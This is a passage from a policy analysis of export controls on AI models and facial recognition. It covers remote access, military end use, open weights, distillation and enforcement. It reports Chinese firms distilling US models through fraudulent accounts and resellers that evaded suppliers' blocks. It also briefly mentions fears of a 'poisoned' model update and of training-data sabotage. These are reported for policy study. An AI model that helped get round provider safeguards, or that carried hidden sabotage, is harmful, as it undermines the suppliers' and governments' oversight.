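A company could avoid the risk by refusing every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and the other fields on the control lists, but it would lose many legitimate customers to foreign models without these limits. Just Security recommends that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, and consider what foreign models can already provide. The problem is more manageable for a developer's own staff, because the company knows its employees' nationalities and can record how they use unreleased models, as defence contractors already do with other controlled information.

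The theory has several weaknesses as a defence of the June order. Lutnick's letter named the two models, not a class of answers, and the Harvard essay notes that answers a model has yet to write are at most "potential access". Most requests to a model also have nothing to do with controlled technology. A licence requirement for missile designs does not obviously allow the government to stop a Canadian lawyer from using a model to draft a contract. The theory would also apply to every capable American model, including those the government has not restricted.

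### Online use in China and Europe

China has taken the opposite position from the one the US government took in June. Its draft controls of October 2026 would require a licence to transfer a restricted model abroad, but not to offer it online. A Chinese developer would need a licence to install a top-ten model on a foreign hospital's servers, but not to let a foreign army use the same model over the internet. The rule makes sense for a government that mainly wants to keep its technology at home, and it lets Chinese companies sell online access abroad without a licence, but it does little to control what foreign users do with the models' answers.

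The EU has a common definition of an export, but national authorities apply it differently. The definition, in Regulation 2021/821, includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. That could cover sharing a password as well as a file. Bromley and Maletta name three acts that states might treat as the export.

Suppose a European company keeps a listed design program on a server in Frankfurt and sells a subscription to an engineering firm in Brazil. The firm runs the program in a browser and downloads nothing. An authority that counts only downloads as exports would find no export. If the authority counts giving access, the company needs a licence before it issues the password. If it counts uploading, the result depends on where the server is. Loading the program in Frankfurt was not an export because nothing left the EU, but loading it onto a server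 in São Paulo would be one, even before anyone used it.

This disagreement has had little effect on frontier models so far, because the EU's list does not name them. It would matter if an authority used the Article 4 catch-all against a developer whose model an embargoed army was using online. Two companies with the same product and the same customer could then receive different answers because they were based in different member states.

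### Facial recognition as an online service

A police force can buy face matching in the same way. It uploads a photograph through the supplier's interface, the supplier's computers compare the face with a database, and the police receive a name and a score. The supplier has not exported anything under BIS's older view of cloud services.

The July 2024 proposal to add facial recognition to the Commerce Control List would have left a gap for remote access. An American company would have needed a licence to send the software to most foreign police forces, but possibly not to run searches for them on servers in Virginia. Treating the search results as controlled technology would not close the gap, because a name and a score contain no information on how to develop, produce or use a listed item. The US-person rule would not cover an ordinary police force searching for protesters, because it applies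 only to work for military-intelligence bodies or in support of other prohibited end uses.

European authorities that count remote access as an export could require a licence for the online search, but only if the software were on the EU list or covered by a catch-all. Elsewhere, the supplier decides whether to provide access. A company that runs the searches itself can at least see that an account exists and cut off its access, as Microsoft did with part of the service it provided to Israeli military intelligence.

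The gap is smaller for armies because they are more likely to need a local copy of the software, for example in a drone that identifies people from the air or at a checkpoint with a poor connection. Sending that copy abroad is an export under any definition.

### What would settle the question

A court nearly considered this question in the summer of 2026. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company in San Jose, California, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside, arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its lawyers write in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case once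 access returned. No court ruled on whether access to Fable 5 was an export.

Another case may not come soon. The Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the government exceeded its powers or violated the constitution. Developers also have reasons not to sue. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, and Kessler told the House in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. A company can obey a letter for three weeks and change its behaviour without any judge reviewing the letter. A court ruling would be more likely if an order lasted for months and ruined a customer in the meantime.

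BIS could instead write a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified, to tell all developers which technical features concern the government. The Harvard essay also says BIS could in principle have avoided the export problem by classifying the models. But a classification only identifies the item. BIS would still have to say whether a user who receives a model's answer receives the item, and it would need to change its definition of "release" or withdraw its old opinions on cloud services.

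A rule would also need a standard for choosing which models to restrict, and Hoefer contrasts two. BIS could restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available models do not. This would keep controls rare, but officials would have to know what every competing model can do. BIS could instead restrict any model with a sensitive ability, which is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. Developers could not tell from the June order which standard the government had in mind.

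No rule can give BIS more power than the statute does. BIS may have been wary of this limit when it restricted the remote use of advanced chips in November 2026. It attached the licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring that renting them was an export. The Treasury's sanctions powers are an alternative, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and an AI model's answers might qualify.

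Congress could remove the doubt about BIS's authority. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network. The commerce secretary would first have to find that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. According to Congress Docket, the narrower Senate version covers only cloud infrastructure, such as rented computing power, and only users connected with China and other listed countries. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, calls the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow even for remote access to chips.

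The table shows how each approach would treat four foreign users. Under either bill, BIS could require a licence only after the secretary found a serious risk.

| User | BIS's older opinions | Order of 12 June 2026 | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China renting US chips online | No export | Not covered | BIS could require a licence | BIS could require a licence |
| Company in China using Fable 5 online | No export | Licence required | BIS could require a licence | Probably not covered |
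| Lawyer in Toronto using Fable 5 | No export | Licence required | BIS could require a licence | Not covered |
| French student in Boston using Fable 5 on servers elsewhere | No export | Licence required | BIS could require a licence | Not covered |

The House bill would settle whether BIS may control access, but it includes little detail on how BIS should do so. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of any planned regulations, and that duty might not apply to a private letter to one company. Rozenshtein wants Congress to add standards and a defined process, and Anthropic has asked for something similar. The defence bill published on 8 December 2026 requires neither. Its remote-access provision concerns AI chips, so Congress could pass the bill without settling whether the lawyer in Toronto is receiving an export.

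## Whether rules can tell military use from civilian use

Even when a transfer is clearly an export, many of the rules apply only if it is also military. The munitions list covers software made for weapons, and the catch-all rules for conventional arms cover military customers and military end uses. But an army can use the same face-matching program as a stadium and the same language model as a law firm. Cases from Ukraine, Gaza, the West Bank and Serbia show how the rules apply to such products, though in several of them the product never crossed a border.

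### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied billions of photographs of faces from public websites. A customer uploads a picture, and the service returns matching faces with links to the pages they came from. The company sells the service mainly to police. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told The Record that users must enter a case number and a type of crime before each search.

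Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Ton-That offered Ukrainian officials free access to Clearview AI's facial recognition service. Bergengruen reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that 20 months later more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using it and had run at least 350,000 searches. IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* reports that the defence ministry was one of the first users.

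Ukrainian officials used Clearview's facial recognition for very different jobs. They identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials, and published the names of dead soldiers so that families in Russia could find them. Guards looked for infiltrators at checkpoints. Prosecutors traced 198 children missing from Ukrainian orphanages and shelters, and the State Bureau of Investigation identified drug dealers. Ukrainian officials and the company reported these results, and both had reasons to praise the service. SIPRI thinks Clearview probably also directly supported military operations, but doesn't describe one.

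Clearview is not known to have needed a licence. No control list named facial recognition, and Ukraine was not subject to an arms embargo or to the US rule on military end users. Clearview also ran the searches on its own computers, which would count as a service under BIS's older opinions. Giving access for free made no difference, since export controls apply to gifts as well as sales.

A rule limited to military use would have been hard to apply here. An official could use one account on the same day to catch an infiltrator at a checkpoint, which is close to a military use, and to find a missing child, which is not. Ton-That says the agencies' administrators can see who is searching and why, and that Clearview can withdraw access. The company could therefore treat some searches differently from others.

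### Armies that bought from companies at home

The clearest military product among these cases is the drone version of RealNetworks' SAFR program. SIPRI dates the contract to 2023 and names the US Army as the customer, but the contract quoted in Vice's *US Military Signs Contract to Put Facial Recognition on Drones* was with the US Air Force, which paid $729,056. TechSpot's *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet* dates the contract to 2021 and reports that RealNetworks finished the work by the end of 2022.

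According to wording quoted in Biometric Update's *US military says it can put facial recognition into robot drones*, the adapted program was for special operations, including target acquisition, and the project would also "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot". The company also mentioned using it for rescue missions and guarding perimeters.

RealNetworks and the buyer were both American, so the sale needed no export licence. If RealNetworks had sold the adapted program to a foreign air force, the munitions list would probably have covered it.

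In Gaza, too, the supplier and the army were from the same country. The New York Times' *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024) relies mainly on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said military intelligence brought in the Israeli company Corsight after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, at first to help find hostages. During the ground offensive, soldiers used the system to look for people suspected of ties to Hamas and other armed groups. The soldiers carried cameras equipped with it and set up checkpoints on roads people were using to flee the fighting.

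Corsight's software struggled with grainy footage and partly hidden faces, so the officers added Google Photos, a free service for storing and sharing pictures. They uploaded a database of known people and used the search function to find the same faces elsewhere. One officer said Google's service was better than other technology at matching partly visible faces. The army kept using Corsight's software because it could customise it.

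Corsight supplied the army without sending anything across a border, and the army was not selling the equipment to a foreign customer when it took it into Gaza. Google is American, so its service might count as an export if online access does. Even then, neither US rule on military customers covers Israel, and no licence is known to have been needed. A Google spokesman told the newspaper that the product "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs", but the officers supplied the identities themselves.

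AnyVision, an Israeli company later renamed Oosto, supplied face scanners for crossings where Palestinians enter Israel from the West Bank, and compared them to the systems at some airports. Microsoft, an investor in the company, hired former US attorney general Eric Holder to lead an audit after press reports that AnyVision's technology also powered a secret mass surveillance programme. The Times of Israel's *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup* reports that the auditors could not substantiate the claim. Microsoft still sold its stake, because a minority investor could not oversee how AnyVision's customers used the technology.

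The audit is evidence against the alleged programme, but not against the claim that the scanners were at military crossings. The supplier and the customer were again both Israeli, so there was no export. AnyVision also had deals in Russia and Hong Kong, according to Biometric Update's *Oosto bought for $125M, far less than $352M raised*. Israeli export law could have applied to those deals.

### Chinese equipment in East Jerusalem and Serbia

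The Chinese company Hikvision sells surveillance cameras to Israel's army, police and security agencies through an Israeli distributor, according to AFSC's *Hangzhou Hik-Vision Digital Technology Co Ltd*. The entry is part of the Quaker organisation's database of companies it links to human rights abuses. In *Automated Apartheid*, Amnesty International's researchers report finding Hikvision cameras in occupied East Jerusalem, many of them models that can recognise faces. They suspect a connection with Mabat 2000, the police surveillance system in the Old City, but could not establish who supplied its facial recognition software.

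Checkpoints in Hebron, in the West Bank, use a system called Red Wolf, which scans Palestinians' faces, adds unknown people to a database without their consent and helps determine who may pass. Amnesty campaigns for a ban on such systems, but its account of Red Wolf is based on field visits, interviews with residents and soldiers' testimony. The New York Times describes a related phone app, Blue Wolf, as homegrown. When an army writes its own software, export authorities have no supplier to license.

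Hikvision's cameras crossed a border, so China's export control law could have applied, but no licence is known. Amnesty also found cameras sold by TKH Security, a Dutch company. If TKH exported them from the Netherlands, the EU's catch-all rules would probably not have required a licence, because there was no EU arms embargo on Israel at the time and the guidelines on cyber-surveillance exclude ordinary surveillance cameras.

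Knowing whether a customer is a police force or an army may tell regulators little about how it will use facial recognition. Police run the cameras in East Jerusalem and the army controls the checkpoints in Hebron, but both use facial recognition to watch a population under occupation. A rule limited to armed forces would cover Hebron but leave out most of East Jerusalem.

Serbia's interior ministry signed a partnership with the Chinese company Huawei in 2017 to build a "Safe City" system in Belgrade. *DW*, a summary published by the Serbian journalists' association NUNS, describes classified documents about a network that links cameras to police terminals and command centres. Another 42 local governments have bought surveillance cameras, some of which can recognise faces, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*.

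There is no good evidence that Serbian police have used the facial recognition software. RFE/RL (2022), the US-funded broadcaster, found no instance of it at protests or elsewhere. Instead, plainclothes officers had filmed protesters to identify them later. The European Values Center's *China's Digital Footprint Expands Through Serbia* notes that Serbian law provides no basis for using the software. In 2021, after public opposition, the government withdrew a bill that would have provided one, but it has continued to buy software and services from Huawei.

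Chinese law could also have applied to these exports, and again no licence is known. RFE/RL reports that the interior ministry has refused to release its purchase records, citing national security. A military end-use rule would not have covered a police system in a country under no embargo. A rule about repression would have required officials to predict what the police might do once the law changed. If the ministry needed new software to turn on face matching, sending it would be a separate export, so officials might get a second chance to decide.

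### General models in military work

Armed forces have adopted general-purpose AI models quickly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public information up to 2024, list two early examples as demonstrations, both based on Meta's Llama model. The American company Scale AI built Defense Llama for command, targeting and report writing, and ChatBIT is a tool for China's army.

By 2025 American agencies could use Anthropic's Claude Gov for intelligence analysis, and the Israeli defence ministry was using Microsoft's AI services. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare did not rule out using a model to help with targeting, as long as a person made the decision.

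All the American contracts were domestic, so export law did not apply. Microsoft's service to Israel crossed a border, but the US rules on military customers do not cover Israel. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used an American coding agent for espionage. The supplier might have needed a licence if the group worked for military intelligence and if online access counts as an export. But spies hide who they work for, so the supplier could not have known to apply for one.

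The same model does both military and office work. An officer might ask it to summarise repair records for a fleet of trucks, translate 200 intercepted messages, and rank ten buildings by how many of the messages came from each. Summarising the repair records is routine office work, translating the messages is intelligence work, and the ranking could help someone choose a target. The supplier may see none of these requests.

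Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for systems that meet two conditions. The system must need AI to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only as advice. These conditions would cover the ranking if commanders used it to plan a strike, but not the truck records. They suit an army checking its own systems better than a company deciding whether to export a model, because the company would have to know in advance how the model will be used.

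### Personal data and the argument of *Mind the Gap*

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that governments have been worrying about the wrong military uses of AI. US policy had concentrated on whether a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). The paper argues that commercial models can spread these capabilities to anyone, including hostile states.

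Personal data is central to the argument. Developers train models on personal data that they collect from websites or buy from data brokers. The models retain traces of this data, and researchers have extracted some just by asking questions. A foreign intelligence service could therefore use a commercial model to learn about people or groups it wanted to target. Existing methods cannot reliably make a model forget such data, so Khlaaf and colleagues want developers to remove it before training. They also suggest keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

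The paper rejects the usual controls. Computing thresholds miss small models that an army has tuned for one task, and almost no model had reached 10²⁶ operations in 2024. It argues that controls on model weights achieve little because attackers can copy a model's abilities and extract its training data through ordinary online access.

Events since 2024 support the paper's general warning. Intelligence agencies and armed forces now use commercial models, and the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used them too. The worry about building military systems on commercial models came up again in 2026, when the US government argued in court that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. The paper had warned of hidden sabotage, though mainly by outsiders tampering with training data.

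Its criticism of controls on weights now looks too strong. Despite distillation through online access, the best closed models still had a clear lead in the cyber tests of July 2026, so their weights still had value. More models have also passed 10²⁶ training operations since 2024, although the objection about small military models still stands.

The claim about personal data in training has much less support. In the known cases, the customers supplied the data. Unit 8200 had its own recordings of phone calls, and the officers in Gaza uploaded their own database to Google Photos. Clearview used ordinary people's pictures, including more than two billion images from Russian social media, to build a tool for a country at war. That supports the paper's concern about personal data, but Clearview looks up stored pictures rather than relying on information a language model retains from training.

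In the paper's closest example, someone connected camera glasses to a face-search service, which found web pages about a stranger. A language model then read the pages and worked out the person's name and job. A model trained without any personal data could do the same if it could read the pages. Removing personal data from training would protect privacy but would probably do little to stop this kind of surveillance.

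The paper also discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that scores Palestinians on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, Lavender is not a general-purpose model. It was the Israeli army's own specialised system, so controls on commercial models would not have prevented its use.

### False matches at a checkpoint and a passport gate

Mistakes have different consequences in war. The following calculation uses hypothetical numbers to compare a military checkpoint with a passport gate.

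Suppose 20,000 people pass a checkpoint camera in a day, and 20 of them are on a list of 5,000 wanted people. The software compares every face with every picture on the list. It confuses two different people only once in a million comparisons, which sounds excellent. But it makes 5,000 comparisons for each passer-by:

19,980 people × 5,000 comparisons × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 100 false alerts

If the system also recognises 18 of the 20 wanted people, the soldiers receive 118 alerts, of which 100, or about 85 per cent, concern the wrong person. With 50,000 people on the list, nearly 1,000 innocent people would set off an alert each day. Even if a careful second look led soldiers to dismiss nine out of ten of the original 100 false alerts, they would still stop ten people a day by mistake.

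At a passport gate, the software compares each traveller only with the photograph in their passport. Its usual mistake is failing to match a traveller to their own photograph. If this happened to 0.5 per cent of 20,000 travellers, 100 people would have to see an officer, who could check their papers and let them through. At a military checkpoint, a similar number of people could face arrest or interrogation by soldiers who had no time or reason to doubt the software.

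Clearview claims 99.85 per cent accuracy, and TechSpot gives 98.85 per cent for SAFR. Neither figure shows how many innocent people would set off an alert in a given crowd, because that depends on the length of the watchlist, the quality of the pictures and how similar two faces must be to count as a match.

An Israeli officer told The New York Times that the facial recognition system in Gaza had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. A correct match can also lead to a wrongful arrest. Soldiers stopped the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint in November 2023 after the system recognised him. He was on the wanted list because someone from his town had named him as a Hamas operative, but intelligence officers said that his file contained no specific evidence linking him to Hamas. Abu Toha says that the army beat and interrogated him for two days, and that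 soldiers later called it a mistake.

Facial recognition also cannot establish whether an attack would be lawful. The legal researcher Emelie Andersin explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that a match may reveal who a person is, but not whether that person is a civilian or a fighter who has surrendered. Andersin cites reports that Lavender recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks of the war, with an error rate of 10 per cent. If both figures are right, about 3,700 of those recommendations were errors. One source said checking a target sometimes took only 20 seconds.

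### Four possible dividing lines

A government could separate military from civilian transfers in several ways:

- by design intent, controlling products made or modified for military equipment;
- by customer, controlling supplies to armed forces and military intelligence;
- by end use, controlling supplies that help an army find, detain or attack people;
- by performance, controlling products that can find strangers in a crowd, or general models that pass a size or ability threshold.

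The table shows which cases each would cover if it applied to domestic supplies and online access as well as ordinary exports.

| Case | Border crossed | Design intent | Customer | End use | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview in Ukraine | Online only | No | Defence ministry only | Some searches | Yes |
| SAFR for US drones | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Corsight in Gaza | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
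| Google Photos in Gaza | Online only | No | If Google knew | If Google knew | Unclear |
| AnyVision at crossings | No | Unclear | Yes | Disputed | If it searched a watch list |
| Hikvision in East Jerusalem | Yes | No | Army, not police | Unclear | Some cameras |
| Huawei in Serbia | Yes | No | No | No | Some cameras |
| Claude Gov | No | Unclear | Yes | Some tasks | Probably |
| Coding agent in 2025 espionage | Online only | No | If the supplier knew | If the supplier knew | Probably |

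Only the Hikvision and Huawei cases clearly involved exports of goods. No definition of "military" would have made export law apply to the SAFR, Corsight, AnyVision or Claude Gov cases.

Design intent is the easiest criterion to prove, but SAFR is the only product that clearly meets it. Corsight's software might also meet it if the army's customisation changed it enough. The criterion is weak because it misses Google Photos, a free consumer product that an army preferred to a specialist one for some work.

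A rule based on who the customer is would cover most of the military cases. Companies can usually understand such a rule, although it would also cover an army's payroll software unless it were limited to certain products. It would miss the Serbian police and customers who hide their identity. Adding police would cover the cases in Serbia and East Jerusalem, but the rule would then no longer separate military from civilian use. Including police might still be the better choice for facial recognition, because a person arrested at a protest suffers the same harm whether a soldier or a police officer makes the arrest.

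Controls based on end use come closest to addressing what governments worry about. They would allow Ukraine to use facial recognition to search for missing children and still require a licence for targeting. But the supplier has to know the use in advance. Clearview's customers changed tasks from one search to the next, and Serbia bought equipment for uses that its law did not yet allow.

A performance test avoids these questions because an official can apply it before anyone uses the product. But it would cover products sold to shops as well as those sold to armies, and it has to measure the right thing. If an entry covered only software above a certain accuracy, it would control the best products and leave out the ones most likely to misidentify people. A test based on function, such as searching a crowd for strangers, would avoid this problem.

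The best approach for facial recognition is probably to decide which exports need a licence by what the system does, and whether to grant the licence by who the customer is and how they intend to use it. Officials could then approve Clearview's service to Ukraine quickly and examine a police system for a country without privacy laws more closely. This approach is less promising for general models, because they do so many things that the licence requirement would cover millions of ordinary users. It is more practical to start with the customer for these models, even though spies will sometimes pass the checks.

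### Evidence that would settle the choice

Clearview's search records would show how often customers mix military and civilian work. If each Ukrainian agency mostly used the service for one purpose, a rule based on the customer would be accurate enough. If soldiers, detectives and prosecutors all ran every kind of search, regulators would need to set conditions on individual uses, and suppliers would have to audit them.

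Corsight's development records would help to test whether design intent can separate military software from civilian software. They might show that the army needed months of custom work before the software was useful in Gaza, in which case the existing munitions list could cover more exports than it seems to. If soldiers could use the commercial version after changing a few settings, the list would cover very little.

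For general models, researchers could give the same intelligence tasks to an ordinary commercial model and to a version tuned on military data. A large difference in performance would support controls on the tuned version, while a small one would mean that design intent barely matters. Researchers could test the claim in *Mind the Gap* by training two otherwise identical models, one with personal data and one without, and asking both to identify people, first without web access and then with it.

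Independent trials of facial recognition should use dusty, badly lit pictures and wanted lists of different lengths, and report how many innocent people set off an alert. The Serbian interior ministry's purchase records could show whether the police already have everything they need to recognise faces. If they still need software from Huawei, a licensing authority could attach conditions to its delivery. Otherwise, an export licence would have been useful only before the first sale.

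## Whether controls can hold when software can be copied

A licence requirement can stop a transfer only if officials decide before the recipient has the product, and they have very little time when the product is software. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 1.4 terabytes and would take about 20 minutes to send abroad over a 10-gigabit connection, which is ordinary for a data centre. A face-matching model with 65 million parameters is about 260 megabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. Anyone who receives either model can copy it again, and governments cannot recall the copies.

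### The exemption for published models

Officials usually have no decision to make about open-weight models, because American, Wassenaar and Chinese rules all exempt what is already public. Under the American and Wassenaar rules, software is public if people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Under China's October draft, open releases would get an automatic licence, so the government would know about them but would not stop them.

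The exemption applies once a model's weights are published, whatever the model can do. An American company would need a licence to send unpublished weights to a Belarusian army laboratory. If the company posted the same weights on a public website, the laboratory could download them without anyone needing a licence.

Many open-weight licences forbid certain uses, and Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. A developer that imposes such a ban probably still qualifies for the exemption, because the test concerns restrictions on sharing the software, not on using it. A developer that approved every downloader individually and forbade them to share the files would have a weaker claim to have published the software.

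Governments could narrow the exemption for the most capable models. The United States has not done so. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that Llama and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss are available worldwide. Even a new American rule would not restrict the most popular open models, which are Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen family has passed one billion downloads, and other developers have built more than 200,000 models from it, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026).

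Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Bloomberg that Chinese open models account for more than 60 per cent of the AI tokens used in the United States, according to *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026). The figure is surprisingly high, and Michael was arguing for American alternatives. If it is roughly right, restricting American open models would send more users to Chinese ones.

China might restrict the supply of open-weight models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (August 2026) saw the government moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models for security and limiting the most sensitive models to domestic use. The automatic licence in the October draft is milder. A stricter rule would cut foreign users off from future versions, but they would keep the copies they already have.

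### Open-weight models in military hands

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, the Chinese military tool based on Llama. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six researchers from three institutions had described it in a paper that June. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers took an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

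The extra training needed little computing power. If each record was 500 tokens long, one pass through all of them would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about three hours on a single modern training chip. Meta had trained its models of that size on at least a trillion tokens, which took roughly 20,000 times as much computing. Meta said the researchers had broken its terms, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

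Chinese developers no longer depend on Llama, though many started with it, according to Stanford HAI. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the Chinese military sought tools based on DeepSeek's models. One unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber operations training ground that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

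These documents are good evidence of demand but little evidence of performance. The procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of notices are a tiny share. BusinessWorld reports that Reuters saw a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, but could not verify all of those that Jamestown had found. Specialists at a Chinese artillery academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small autonomous vehicles in the field, and that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

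In June 2025 an American official accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military, and China's defence ministry called the accusation "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). The tenders do not settle that dispute, because an army can build on published weights without the developer's help, and the developer may never find out. When a Chinese unit adapts a Chinese model, no export takes place, so American licensing can affect this only through the chips.

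### Distillation as a way round controls on weights

Closed American models have also contributed to Chinese military work, although their weights stayed in the United States. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

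AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an example of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Only text crossed the border, in a file small enough to fit on a memory stick. A control-list entry for model weights would not apply to that text, and most such answers contain no controlled technical data.

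On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models for its Kimi series, and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The companies allegedly used fraudulent accounts and resellers that removed identifying information, and switched automatically to another route when a supplier blocked one. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", without saying that the government directed them.

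China's commerce ministry replied the next day, calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accusing the United States of double standards and promising countermeasures against any sanctions (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Hsiao (2026) gives the ministry some support in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reporting that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But those developers used weights that Chinese companies had published for others to use, whereas the advisory describes customers hiding their identity to get round a supplier's restrictions. Distillation itself is not illegal, and a breach of OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms is primarily a contract matter.

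Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three have an interest in the answer, and none gave a measurement.

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an April 2026 essay by the research group Epoch AI, tried to estimate how much distillation helps companies with about a tenth of the computing power of those at the frontier. Distillation might let such a company reach similar ability with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. If it needed four times less, for example, it would still need two and a half times the computing power it has. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and the essay appeared before Kimi K3 and the September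 advisory.

Smaller students also learn less, and they lose more of some skills than others. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a student with 1.5 billion parameters, the score fell from 97.3 to 83.9 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and from 71.5 to 33.8 per cent on difficult science questions. Distillation may therefore help an army that wants one narrow skill more than a company that wants to match a frontier model at everything.

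*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a paper in which members of a Chinese military unit trained small models to summarise computer code using the outputs of GPT-3.5, a technique called distillation. They reported almost no loss of quality. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group distilled security models to run inside street cameras and pick out faces in poor light, although such work seems to start mostly from Chinese models. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but "not decisive". Chinese journals publish slowly, so the papers mostly describe experiments on American models from 2023 and 2024.

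Suppliers can do more about distillation than licensing officers can. They can look for accounts that send unusual numbers of similar questions, share what they find and close the accounts. The three agencies also suggested that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and never know. Blocking the account would be fairer, but a real distiller would then know they had been detected and could open another.

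### Enforcing transfers that nobody ships

Even when a transfer needs a licence, someone has to notice that it happened. SIPRI considers forensic audits necessary. An auditor can compare a company's licences with its computer logs, which show who opened the model files, from where, and how much data left the network. Forensic specialists can also recover deleted messages and match a file on a customer's computer with the original, because identical files produce the same digital fingerprint. But if the customer retrains the model even slightly, the fingerprint changes.

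Large models are harder to copy unnoticed than small ones. A terabyte leaving a developer's network at night should set off an alarm, while a 260-megabyte facial recognition model looks like any other attachment.

Exporters do most of the work of applying the controls. A company can classify each model before anyone shares it, restrict who can open the weights and train staff to ask before sending files abroad. Universities find this harder because sharing results is part of their purpose. Suppose a researcher in Munich trains a model to recognise armoured vehicles for a drone maker and emails it to a co-author in Seoul. The researcher may think of this as scientific collaboration, but if the model is specially designed for a listed drone, the email is an export that needs a licence.

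In 2008, a jury convicted the American professor J. Reece Roth of illegally giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to technical data from a US Air Force drone project, and he went to prison. His university's export control officer had warned him, which helped prosecutors prove that the violation was wilful. A researcher who had never heard of export controls would be much harder to convict, but could still face civil penalties.

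No government is known to have prosecuted or fined anyone under export control law for transferring a trained AI model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the best-known American criminal case over AI secrets, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer accused of passing information to two Chinese companies. Prosecutors charged the engineer with stealing trade secrets. Trade secret law protects a company's property, so it would not apply if the company itself had chosen to sell the information.

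Penalties for other software show that enforcement is possible. In 2021 the German company SAP admitted that it and its partners had supplied US-origin software and updates to users in Iran more than 20,000 times, and agreed to pay over 8 million dollars. SAP had known for years that it was not blocking downloads from Iranian internet addresses. In 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than 140 million dollars after selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university through a front organisation. Both were large companies with records that investigators could search and US business that they could lose. SAP also reported its own violations, which a small foreign reseller of facial recognition software has less reason to do.

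### The encryption controls of the 1990s

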